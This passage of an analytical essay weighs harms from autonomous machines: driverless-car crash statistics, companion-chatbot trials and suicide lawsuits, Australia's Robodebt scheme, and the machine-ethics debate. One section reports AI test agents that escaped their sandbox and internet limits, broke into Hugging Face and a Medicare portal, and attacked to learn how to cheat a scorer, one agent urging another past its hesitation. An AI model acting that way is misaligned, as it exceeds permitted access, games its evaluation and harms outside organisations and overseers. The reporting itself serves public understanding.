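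Her lawyers said that she had been reading work messages on one phone while the programme played on another. She had told the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet, but its records showed no such activity. The lawyers also argued that Uber shared the blame because it had sent her out without a second operator. The outcome may have been legally correct, but the person held responsible had the least power to change the software, the brakes or the staffing.

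### Crash rates compared with human drivers

To compare how often automated cars and human drivers injure people, researchers need each group's crash count and mileage, which a single case like the Tempe crash does not provide. US companies must report crashes involving automated vehicles to the federal regulator, but they do not have to report mileage. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its mileage voluntarily, so the best comparisons use Waymo's cars.

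Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made one such comparison in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American motor insurers. Companies had to report even trivial contact, whereas human drivers leave many crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes between 2021 and 2024, and judged that a reasonable person would or might have called the police in 22 per cent of them.

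Of these crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. The cars' crash rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers in the same areas, and their injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower. The results varied by city, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, though the sample was small.

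Waymo's own comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, or 82 per cent fewer. It counts 7 crashes that injured pedestrians and estimates that human drivers would have had about 93 over the same distance. It also reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 55 fewer than expected for human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), an earlier journal article, covered 56.7 million miles and, by Waymo's account, found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

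Waymo raises the injury rate for human drivers to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that go unreported. Teoh and colleagues consider this kind of correction reasonable, but point out that it assumes unreported crashes resemble the minor ones that automated vehicle companies report. The correction makes only a modest difference for injuries. Without it, the human rate falls to about 2.56 per million miles (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's rate is still 74 per cent lower.

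The choice of streets for the comparison may matter more. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while the IIHS found 35 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes. The figures cover different kinds of crash and different years. Waymo also adjusts the human rate to match the parts of the city where its cars drive most, whereas the IIHS used average rates for the whole urban area. If Waymo's cars spend more time on busy central streets, the adjustment is fair and the IIHS figure understates their advantage.

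In an independent study, *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) collected reports of 2,450 crashes from every company that reports to the regulator and used a language model to classify the companies' descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other party, but the model classified only 7 that way. Jang thinks the model's classifications followed the companies' framing. The IIHS researchers may have read more critically, but they relied on the same sort of descriptions.

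Empty cars also distort the comparison. About half of the driverless crashes in Jang's data involved an automated vehicle with nobody inside to injure. Among the more serious crashes that Jang compared, someone got hurt in 28 per cent of the driverless cases and 66 per cent of the human ones. When Jang counted only automated vehicles with people inside, the driverless figure rose to 44 per cent, so empty cars explained about 42 per cent of the gap. They probably lower Waymo's injury figures as well, and although having nobody in the car does prevent injuries, it is not evidence of better driving.

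Even so, Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, automated vehicles hit other vehicles only about 12 times for every 100 times other vehicles hit them. The ratio for human drivers is one to one. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40 per cent less often per mile than human drivers, which suggests that the difference isn't due to automated cars braking so abruptly that others run into them.

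Some critics object to using the average human driver as the baseline. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) accepts that being safer than people is better than nothing but calls it "still an unlivable standard". The human average includes old cars and people who drive drunk, tired or distracted. An insurance study, in which Waymo took part with the insurer Swiss Re, partly addresses the age of the cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles than human drivers in recent cars with modern safety features. The study does not compare Waymo's cars with sober, attentive drivers, which would be a harder test.

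Studies with different methods and funders agree that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than average human drivers, so the evidence for this is strong. The evidence on deaths is weaker because Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, and at that rate we would expect only about three deaths in the distance Waymo has covered. The results also don't cover companies that keep their mileage secret, or ordinary cars with driver assistance, which a person still has to supervise.

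### Perception, design, supervision and dilemmas

We can describe in some detail what caused four of the injuries mentioned so far or in the IIHS study. In the two factory deaths, nothing stopped the robot while a man was within its reach, which suggests that the cause was the design of the workplace or the way people worked in it. Poor perception, design and supervision all contributed to the Tempe crash. The fourth injury happened in San Francisco in 2023, when another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company. The car hit her, misclassified the collision, and dragged her as it tried to pull over. This was a failure of perception, made worse by how the designers had programmed the car to respond after a crash.

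None of the four was a moral dilemma like those in the Moral Machine experiment, in which the machine has to choose whom to hurt. The NTSB also listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars while they were driving themselves. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car, in two a passer-by vandalised it, and in one the car hit a bent post sticking into its lane. The last came closest to a dilemma because it involved a choice between two collisions, but the human operator made that choice. An oncoming vehicle had entered the Uber car's lane, and the operator took control, steered away and hit a parked car.

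In these 41 cases, no machine had to choose between victims. The sample is small and was not random, and 38 of the cases come from one company's test programme. Teoh and colleagues and Jang sorted the crashes in the larger collections by type of collision and did not count dilemmas. Records might also miss some dilemmas, because a car that fails to recognise a pedestrian cannot register a conflict between her safety and someone else's. Still, if dilemmas were a common cause of injury, we would expect at least one clear example among the cases investigators have examined most closely.

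People had nevertheless made a moral choice before the Tempe crash. The one-second pause reduced the danger of needless hard braking, which could injure the operator or cause a rear-end crash, but it increased the danger to anyone the software detected late. Uber's engineers could consider that trade-off for as long as they liked and could have tested it on a closed track.

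## Psychological, economic and digital harm

A machine can harm people without touching them. It can encourage an attachment that displaces friends and family, take money from people who owe nothing, or open other people's files. The investigators of the Tempe crash could measure speeds and distances, but these harms leave other kinds of evidence, some of it much weaker.

### Attachment to robots and chatbots

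Scheutz traced the danger of social robots partly to their limited autonomy. Even simple ones can learn from experience and use it to choose their actions, which prompts people to treat them as agents. Some owners of robot vacuum cleaners have named them, and a few have cleaned the floor themselves so that the robot could rest. Scheutz called such a bond unidirectional because the robot doesn't care about its owner in return. The owner may still give it time, money or trust, and whoever controls the robot can exploit this.

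In *Examining attachment to robots*, Law, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues (2022) rank the risks of attachment by severity. In the mildest cases, an attached owner uses the robot less well than they could. In more severe cases, the owner forms a one-sided bond, or the robot deceives or influences them without their noticing, as the stressed voice in Scheutz and Crowell's experiment may have done. Law and colleagues also think attachment has benefits, and recommend rethinking people's relationships with robots to keep as many of these benefits as possible.

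The main doubt is whether attachment leaves people worse off. Someone who talks to a robot every evening might otherwise have called a friend, or might have sat alone. To find out which is more common, researchers need to compare people who use such a machine with similar people who do not.

The best comparisons involve chatbots, programs that reply to typed or spoken messages. A chatbot normally waits for a message before it replies, so it fails Floridi and Sanders's condition that an agent can change its state without a stimulus. It usually only produces words, and any further action is up to the user. But it selects each reply without a person directing or approving it, so we can treat it as a machine with a low degree of autonomy.

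*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) tested Replika, the most popular companion chatbot in the United States. The researchers randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games. They found no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. People who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported greater effects on their relationships. This last link is a correlation, because the researchers could not assign people to see the chatbot as human.

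The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. With groups of equal size, a simple comparison would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, but could easily miss a smaller one. Ten minutes a day is also very little for someone who has come to depend on a chatbot.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a larger trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers, some of whom worked for ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, varied whether people typed or spoke to the chatbot and what they talked about. People assigned to discuss personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

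People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether people would have been better off without one.

Together, these trials give little reason to think that a few weeks of light use does the average adult much harm, but they provide almost no evidence about rare, severe harm. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial of 981 people would have about a 90 per cent chance of including nobody harmed that way. Among 800 million users, the same rate would mean 80,000 people seriously harmed.

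### Lawsuits over suicides

A growing number of families accuse OpenAI of causing rare but severe harm. Matt and Maria Raine sued the company in 2025 after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, they allege that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts and encouraged him to take his life. OpenAI denies the allegations and says that, to the extent his death can be attributed to any cause, his own misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm.

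Kristie Carrier sued in June 2026 over the death of her 24-year-old daughter, Alice. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* reports her claim that Alice expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times between January 2024 and July 2025, and that OpenAI never alerted her family or a crisis service. Stephanie Gray's suit over the death of her 40-year-old son, Austin Gordon, comes closest to Scheutz's concern. CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* reports that she accuses OpenAI of designing ChatGPT in a way that fosters "unhealthy dependencies". OpenAI called Gordon's death tragic and said it was reviewing the claims and had worked with clinicians to improve ChatGPT's responses to people in distress.

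In October 2026, the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, also sued OpenAI. They allege that 23 days before he died, he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life, and that OpenAI warned neither them nor the authorities. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), the family says police identified long philosophical discussions with an AI as a contributing factor. No court has tested this account.

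By June 2026, OpenAI faced at least 18 related suits in a coordinated proceeding in California, and a separate suit by the state of Florida. Press reports on these cases describe allegations, denials and procedural rulings, but no verdict. One ruling concerned Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, let the suit by Soelberg's estate continue alongside a separate suit over the mother's death. He made no finding about what caused either death. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, agreed in January 2026 to settle suits brought by several families, so those cases will not produce a finding either.

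The conversation logs in these cases are unusually good evidence of what a chatbot told someone, but they can't show whether the person would have lived if the conversations had gone differently. Suicide usually has several causes, and so many people use ChatGPT that some of its users would die by suicide even if it had no effect on them.

The families also make two claims that need different baselines. To judge whether ChatGPT encouraged a death, we would compare what happened with what would have happened without the conversations. For the claim that OpenAI failed to prevent a death, the comparison is with a service that alerted somebody. This second claim concerns an omission, so it depends on what users and parents could reasonably expect.

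In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. At that scale, some users would probably die by suicide whatever the chatbot did, but the company could also foresee these conversations and had many chances to respond better.

### Australia's automated debt notices

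Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated system to look for welfare overpayments. The scheme became known as Robodebt, and a royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported on it in July 2023.

The system compared the income people had declared to the benefits agency with their annual income in tax records. If the figures differed and the person supplied no other evidence, it spread the annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and treated any payment above that amount as a debt.

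Suppose a man earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses his job, and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the second half. He correctly declares that he is earning nothing. Averaging his income over the year's 26 fortnights makes it look as though he earned A$1,000 in each. If each dollar above A$100 reduces the benefit by 50 cents, the system calculates that the agency overpaid him by A$450 a fortnight (0.5 × 900), or A$5,850 over 13 fortnights. He owes nothing. These benefit rules are simplified, but the real scheme made the same error.

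The method is accurate for people who earn the same amount every fortnight but unreliable for casual workers, who are more likely to need benefits. People also had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. Lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that the plan would need a change in the law, but the government went ahead without one.

In 2021 a federal judge, Bernard Murphy, approved a settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. The royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" and put its net cost to the government at about A$565 million. It also heard from two mothers whose sons had killed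 themselves after receiving debt notices.

These totals measure the unlawful claims better than they measure the harm. Some people had been overpaid, though not necessarily by the amount on the notice, so their financial loss was only what they paid beyond what they owed. But the totals leave out the fear, the time people spent trying to disprove debts, and harms such as a missed rent payment, which a refund several years later doesn't undo.

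It is also doubtful whether the machine was autonomous. It followed a fixed rule, so it would not meet Porter's definition, which requires machine learning. But it selected people and calculated their debts with very little human involvement, which puts it at the low end of the definition used here. Officials had chosen the bad rule, and automation applied it to hundreds of thousands of people. A clerk with a calculator could have applied the same rule, but much more slowly, and might have noticed that people on the phone kept explaining the same mistake.

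### Break-ins by software agents

A software agent is a program, now usually built on a language model, that uses a computer to carry out multi-step tasks. It has far more autonomy than a chatbot or the Robodebt system. In 2026, agents that AI companies were training or testing broke into other organisations' computer systems, although nobody had told them to.

The most serious known case began in an OpenAI test of how well its models could break into software. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. The agents bypassed both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July, they entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

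OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. Over six days at OpenAI, they studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents using the board had tasks that were impossible to complete as set. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could cheat it. Many of the agents did not need the attack even for that purpose, because they already had an answer that the scorer would have accepted.

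In their reasoning, some agents identified the attack as outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". The agent paused, then another agent posted an instruction to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline. This is harm by selection in a fairly strict sense, since the agents compared options that would affect Hugging Face differently.

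Hugging Face was the main victim. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran programs on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained passwords, other credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private collections of computer code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and hired outside specialists, but does not give the cost. The company found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets.

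Its customers seem to have lost much less. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces an account that says the agents opened no customer content except five datasets, apparently connected with cybersecurity tests. But OpenAI found that agents had copied some private test data into a public dataset. The agents also affected other companies' customers. OpenAI (2026) said in an update to its first statement that the agents had used four accounts on four outside services, two of them only to read what was there.

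The damage could have been much worse. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that most of the 17,600 actions Hugging Face recorded failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told her that every destructive command the agent sent to the company's cloud services was a simulation that changed nothing. This is only weak evidence that agents in another test would also limit destructive commands to simulations.

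Much of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in how the incident looked. OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also relied heavily on AI systems that it calls "often-unreliable" to read the records. But Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, kept its own log and published its first account before OpenAI admitted involvement. The evidence of a large-scale break-in is therefore strong, though the exact extent of the loss is less certain.

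OpenAI also missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents in an earlier run of the same test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The Australian case began with a more ordinary task, when OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November to reconstruct what happened next.

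OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The team emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed the message until the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

OpenAI told the agency that runs Medicare that it had found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records, taken personal information or deleted data. The agent had read parts of some internal program files and created a small test file. On this account, no patient suffered an identifiable loss, but the government had to pay for an investigation and repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October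 and admitted that the company's response "was not good enough".

Kwon's evidence also showed that the agents' behaviour extended beyond the portal. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian government websites. It had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. This number shows how widespread the behaviour was, but we can't treat it as a count of victims, because an organisation may have been warned without losing anything.

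Information Age reports that Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, have hacked other organisations' websites. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the Australian inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving the country's government websites.

The inquiry's early advice relied on the Medicare breach. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee asked the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. By December the government was considering AI safety legislation for 2027. No later document reported so far contradicts OpenAI's statement about patients' records, but it still rests mainly on the company's own review.

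### Seeing and proving the harm

Psychological, economic and digital harms are harder to detect and prove than physical injuries, each for different reasons. A broken leg is visible at once, and a doctor can confirm it without having seen the machine.

| Kind of harm | How visible it is | How soon it appears | Who can prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment to a chatbot | Often hidden, even from family | Over weeks or months | Researchers for an average effect; a court with the logs for one person |
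| Wrongful debt notice | Obvious to the person, but the pattern is not | When the notice arrives | The person, with old payslips; the agency, from its own records |
| Break-in by a software agent | Hidden unless someone checks the logs | Within hours or days | The victim, if it kept logs; otherwise the developer |

The harm from Robodebt was the easiest to prove once people could compare cases. Each person who received a notice might have thought it was an individual mistake, but the same calculation had produced every notice, so a finding that the method was unlawful applied to hundreds of thousands of people. A single finding is unlikely to prove harm from chatbots on that scale. A court might find that ChatGPT contributed to one death without showing how often such deaths happen, and a controlled trial might find no average effect even if the court was right.

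The discovery of harm by software agents depends largely on whether the developer looks for it. Hugging Face caught its intruders within days, but Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not reported it. The number of known break-ins could therefore rise because agents are doing more damage or because companies are searching harder. OpenAI says it is spending more than US$500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of old records for further incidents.

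## Whether preventing harm requires machines that reason morally

Many of the injuries and losses described so far had fairly ordinary remedies that did not require a machine to reason about right and wrong. A switch on a gate, better software for tracking pedestrians and a proper check of people's payslips would all have prevented harm. Scheutz thinks such remedies will not be enough for robots with more autonomy.

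### Scheutz's argument

Scheutz reasons in four steps:

1. Autonomous robots will meet situations that their designers did not foresee, because nobody can imagine every use that people will find for them.
2. A robot's built-in precautions work only in the cases that its designers considered, so in other cases it will sometimes hurt people.
3. Short of a ban on autonomous robots, the only way to minimise this harm is to give them moral competence, meaning the ability to recognise and resolve moral situations in human-like ways.
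4. Researchers should therefore start building such robots now, without waiting for psychologists and philosophers to agree on what moral competence is.

Robots that learn do not escape the problem, in his view, because learning leaves their designers with even less control.

To show why simple precautions fail, Scheutz tries to repair a robot that follows rules of the form "in situation S, do A". If A is wrong in that situation, a designer can give the robot a list of forbidden actions to check first. His care robot, for example, might be forbidden to give medicine without the supervisor's approval, so it withholds the painkiller. It may then do nothing, which can also be wrong. So the designer adds leaving the patient in pain to the list, and tells the robot to choose the best action that the list allows.

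When the robot cannot reach the supervisor, the list forbids both its options. The rule selects no action, so the robot does nothing, which the list also forbids. As a fallback, the designer could have the robot take the action with the highest utility, a score for how well an action achieves what the robot is supposed to do. Scheutz objects that the highest-scoring action may not be the least harmful. He also thinks that some rights should hold whatever the score, so that a robot never weighs killing someone as just another option.

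The next fix is to include moral value in the score, but then the designer has to decide how to combine it with ordinary factors such as energy use. Suppose a robot finds a badly wounded person, and its score for each action is the moral value minus the energy used. Carrying the person to hospital has a moral value of 10, and calling for help and waiting has a value of 6. If carrying uses 3 units of energy and waiting uses none, the robot carries the person (7 against 6), but if carrying uses 5 units, it waits (5 against 6). The numbers are invented, but Scheutz describes this problem, and he thinks the robot should help directly however much energy it takes.

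A robot may also lack information about how much harm an action would do, and getting that information can be dangerous. Scheutz imagines a military transport vehicle carrying wounded people. To decide whether it can rescue other soldiers behind enemy lines, it would have to drive into enemy territory and assess how strong the enemy is. In other cases, a robot may not have time to calculate anything.

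All this shows that a list of forbidden actions is incomplete, but not that only human-like moral reasoning could complete it. A designer who anticipated failed connections could add a rule that the robot gives one standard dose and records it if the supervisor does not answer within ten minutes. Scheutz would answer, correctly, that designers cannot do this for every case. But a robot that reasons morally also has to notice that something is wrong, and it is most likely to miss this in a situation unlike any its designers prepared it for. A vacuum cleaner that has not detected the cat cannot weigh the cat's interests. Scheutz sets perception aside while working through the rules, and later lists detecting a morally charged situation first among his unsolved questions.

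His other main example is a driverless car that must either hit a boy chasing a ball or swerve into a parked car with someone inside. He thinks either choice would probably kill one person, and that people disagree about which is right. Moral competence might help the car make a more defensible choice, but one person would probably still die. To minimise harm, the car needs to detect the boy sooner or drive more slowly where children are playing.

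### Guards, limits and moral roles

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) attack this argument most directly in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. They examine six reasons people give for building machines that reason morally, including preventing harm, and find all of them inadequate.

They answer the claim that robots will inevitably meet situations nobody foresaw by arguing that people can choose where to use a machine. For example, the designers of AlphaGo could not predict its next move, but this did not matter ethically because the program could only play the board game Go.

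They answer the claim that built-in precautions fail by pointing out that people have always made dangerous tools safe by adding safety features or limiting their use. A lawn mower has a guard over its blades, a lift door has a sensor that stops it closing on people, and people keep chainsaws out of nurseries. They think machine ethicists were the first to propose moral reasoning as a solution to a safety problem.

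They also distinguish being in a moral situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home works among frail people it could hurt, so its trainers make sure it is safe and reliable, but they do not expect it to reason about ethics. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and warns the operator when a caller may be having a heart attack, operates where lives are at stake, but the operator still makes the decision. A robot's presence in a hospital is therefore not, by itself, a reason to give it moral reasoning.

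Finally, van Wynsberghe and Robbins object to the word "moral". They think ethics, which deals with rights, freedoms, values and competing ideas of a good life, should not be reduced to preventing injury. They say researchers who want machines that do not hurt people should call them safe robots. Calling a robot "moral" may encourage users to believe that it cares about them, a false belief that could help a company sell it. They want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

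They add that Scheutz's position leads to absurd results. If every machine that could harm its user needs moral reasoning, and harm includes the misuse of personal data, then phones, fridges and kettles need it too. This is unfair to Scheutz, whose argument concerns machines that make decisions on their own. Industrial robots are a better counterexample, because they have killed people and some have a degree of autonomy. Fences and limits on the robots' speed protect workers without requiring the robots to reason morally.

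The comparison with tools refutes the claim that moral competence is the only way to reduce harm, but it is less clear how far the comparison extends to care robots. A guard works on a lawn mower because the danger always comes from the same place. A robot that cooks, lifts people and hands out medicine could hurt someone in many ways, and limiting it to one of those jobs would remove much of the reason for having it.

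### Cases where safety may not be enough

*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects replies from eight machine ethicists and commentators. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, who reply jointly, accept the distinction between a moral situation and a moral role, and would keep a human in charge where people disagree about the ethics. They say they never thought it inevitable that machines would take over every moral role, only that people were already developing autonomous machines whose actions matter ethically, and that these machines would need ethical principles.

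They also deny that machine ethics is only about preventing harm. A robot looking after a young child might rightly push him over, hurting him a little, to stop him running in front of a speeding car. This is a good objection to giving a robot a simple rule against pushing people. But a robot could handle this case by predicting both injuries and choosing the smaller one, and the child would be just as safe whether we called that moral reasoning or a better safety system.

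The Andersons reply that a learned ethical principle drives everything their machines do, and that this can "ideally" ensure ethical behaviour even in situations nobody anticipated. They report having observed this in their own projects. But a principle learned from medical cases may not cover a fire in the kitchen.

Two of their fellow respondents take positions closer to van Wynsberghe and Robbins. The philosopher Alejandro Rosas thinks that robots with a limited job need only rules that their programmers derive from ethical principles. In his view, moral reasoning becomes necessary when a machine can learn facts about any subject and move around freely. Alan Winfield, a roboticist who has built ethical robots, is sceptical about using them outside the laboratory, but he considered a moratorium premature because nobody was selling such robots.

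Adam Poulsen proposes a compromise in which safety always comes first. His autonomous wheelchair lets an impatient user take over the steering, but locks the controls if the user is about to hit something. This seems sensible most of the time, but a fixed safety rule can itself put someone in danger, as it did when the warehouse robot stopped in front of a running worker. If a pedestrian stepped in front of the wheelchair while it was crossing a road, it would stop even with a lorry approaching.

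Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, give the most careful defence of moral reasoning. They readily agree that a toaster only has to be safe, and that not every machine that could hurt someone needs to make moral judgements. But they consider the choice between safe machines and moral ones a false dichotomy. They name three kinds of case in which safety may not be enough:

- Inaction would allow harm, as when a robot that would never push anyone into a river also does nothing to rescue someone who has fallen in.
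- The safety of two or more people conflicts, as when a robotic triage nurse does not have enough medicine for everyone.
- Safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses to take a medicine.

In each case they add the condition that handing the decision to a person must be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. Corti does not meet this condition, because the operator has time to decide, but a driverless car in an emergency does.

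The first kind of case shows that a robot sometimes has to act to prevent harm, but an engineer could meet that need with a rescue function. A robot can throw a lifebelt whenever it detects a person in the water without understanding why drowning is bad. The third kind is a good reason to build moral reasoning into a care robot, but it isn't mainly about preventing harm, since a robot that respects a patient's refusal may allow more physical harm than one that insists on every dose.

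The conflict between one person's safety and another's is the hardest to dismiss, because someone has to decide who gets the medicine. Still, a hospital could decide this in advance and have the robot apply its policy, as Asaro suggested. Formosa and Ryan would say that a policy cannot cover every combination of patients. They may be right, but their own example of a machine that reasons morally is very simple, a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and, if a crash is unavoidable, steers towards the smaller number. They count this as explicit moral reasoning because the car makes a utilitarian judgement, but an engineer might describe the same program as a rule for reducing casualties.

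They admit that the line between a machine with ethics built in and one that reasons ethically is sometimes unclear. Part of the dispute therefore disappears once both sides describe what a machine does. The remaining question is how much a designer can decide beforehand, which depends on the machine and where it works.

Formosa and Ryan also discuss Robbins's later idea of "envelopment", which means fitting the surroundings to the machine. A dishwasher, for example, washes plates inside a box, where it cannot hit anyone. For driverless cars, the box would be a zone with special signs and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that people could die as a result, because those outside the zones would still depend on more dangerous human drivers. They also expect surprises inside the zones, such as a breakdown or an animal getting in. These are good reasons not to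 confine every car, but they do not show that a car outside such a zone needs moral reasoning. The San Francisco and Phoenix taxis drive among pedestrians, and their lower injury rates are evidence of how well they drive but do not show how they would settle a dilemma.

One of van Wynsberghe and Robbins's examples also works against them. They describe a car that will not start if it detects alcohol on the driver's breath, which traps a woman who has been drinking and is trying to escape a violent partner. They use this to show how hard it is to say what a good machine would do. But the lock is the sort of safeguard they recommend elsewhere, and Formosa and Ryan reply that a car without moral reasoning cannot even take her danger into account. An emergency override would help her without moral reasoning, but some drunk drivers would use it too.

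The objection based on guards and limits therefore still holds for machines with a narrow job, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants moral reasoning in a machine with a broader one. The distinction between a moral situation and a moral role also holds, but it is less useful when no person can step in quickly enough. The complaint about the word "moral" is a fair warning to advertisers, but it does not help us work out how to prevent injuries.

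### A robot that intercepts others

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) describe an attempt to build a robot that acts to prevent harm. Their small wheeled robot has a "consequence engine", a simulation that predicts what would happen to the robot and to others nearby after each of several possible actions.

In the example used to explain the method, a robot and a person are both moving towards a hole. The simulation gives each outcome a danger score from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

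| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Move ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Move straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Move ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and right, risking a slow collision to keep the person out of the hole.

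In the laboratory, a second robot took the person's place, and a marked square 60 centimetres across served as the hole. Only the first robot's system could detect the square. Twice a second, that system simulated about 30 possible actions up to ten seconds ahead. When the first robot came close, the second robot turned away from the hole because of its ordinary obstacle avoidance.

The team ran three sets of trials. With nobody to rescue, the robot avoided the hole every time. With one other robot heading for the hole, it prevented the fall every time, although the paper does not say how many runs there were. In the third set, two robots headed for the hole from equal distances. In a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield (2014) gives the results of the 33 runs:

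| Robots rescued | Runs | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14 | 42% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Both | 3 | 9% |

The robot failed in 14 runs even though it had time to save one of the others. It started towards one, detected the danger to the other, turned, and lost the time it needed. Winfield called this "dithering", and later admitted to a reader that he had used a little too much anthropomorphic licence. The successes depended partly on chance, because no two runs started in exactly the same way. Sometimes the simulation predicted danger to one robot slightly earlier, and the rescuer set off in time.

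Winfield and his colleagues had deliberately left out any rule for choosing between the two robots in danger, partly because they thought ethicists should write it. But almost any rule would have helped. The rescuing robot could have tossed a coin and kept to the result, or stayed with the first robot it approached until that one was safe. Treating the two as equals would be a moral choice by the designer, but the rescuing robot would only need to stop changing direction.

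Formosa and Ryan report that Keith Miller and colleagues had made a similar point, arguing that a more capable robot would solve the problem but a more ethical one would not. Formosa and Ryan answer that any robot, however capable, will sometimes be unable to save everyone. That is true, but it does not explain these 14 failures, in which the robot saved nobody.

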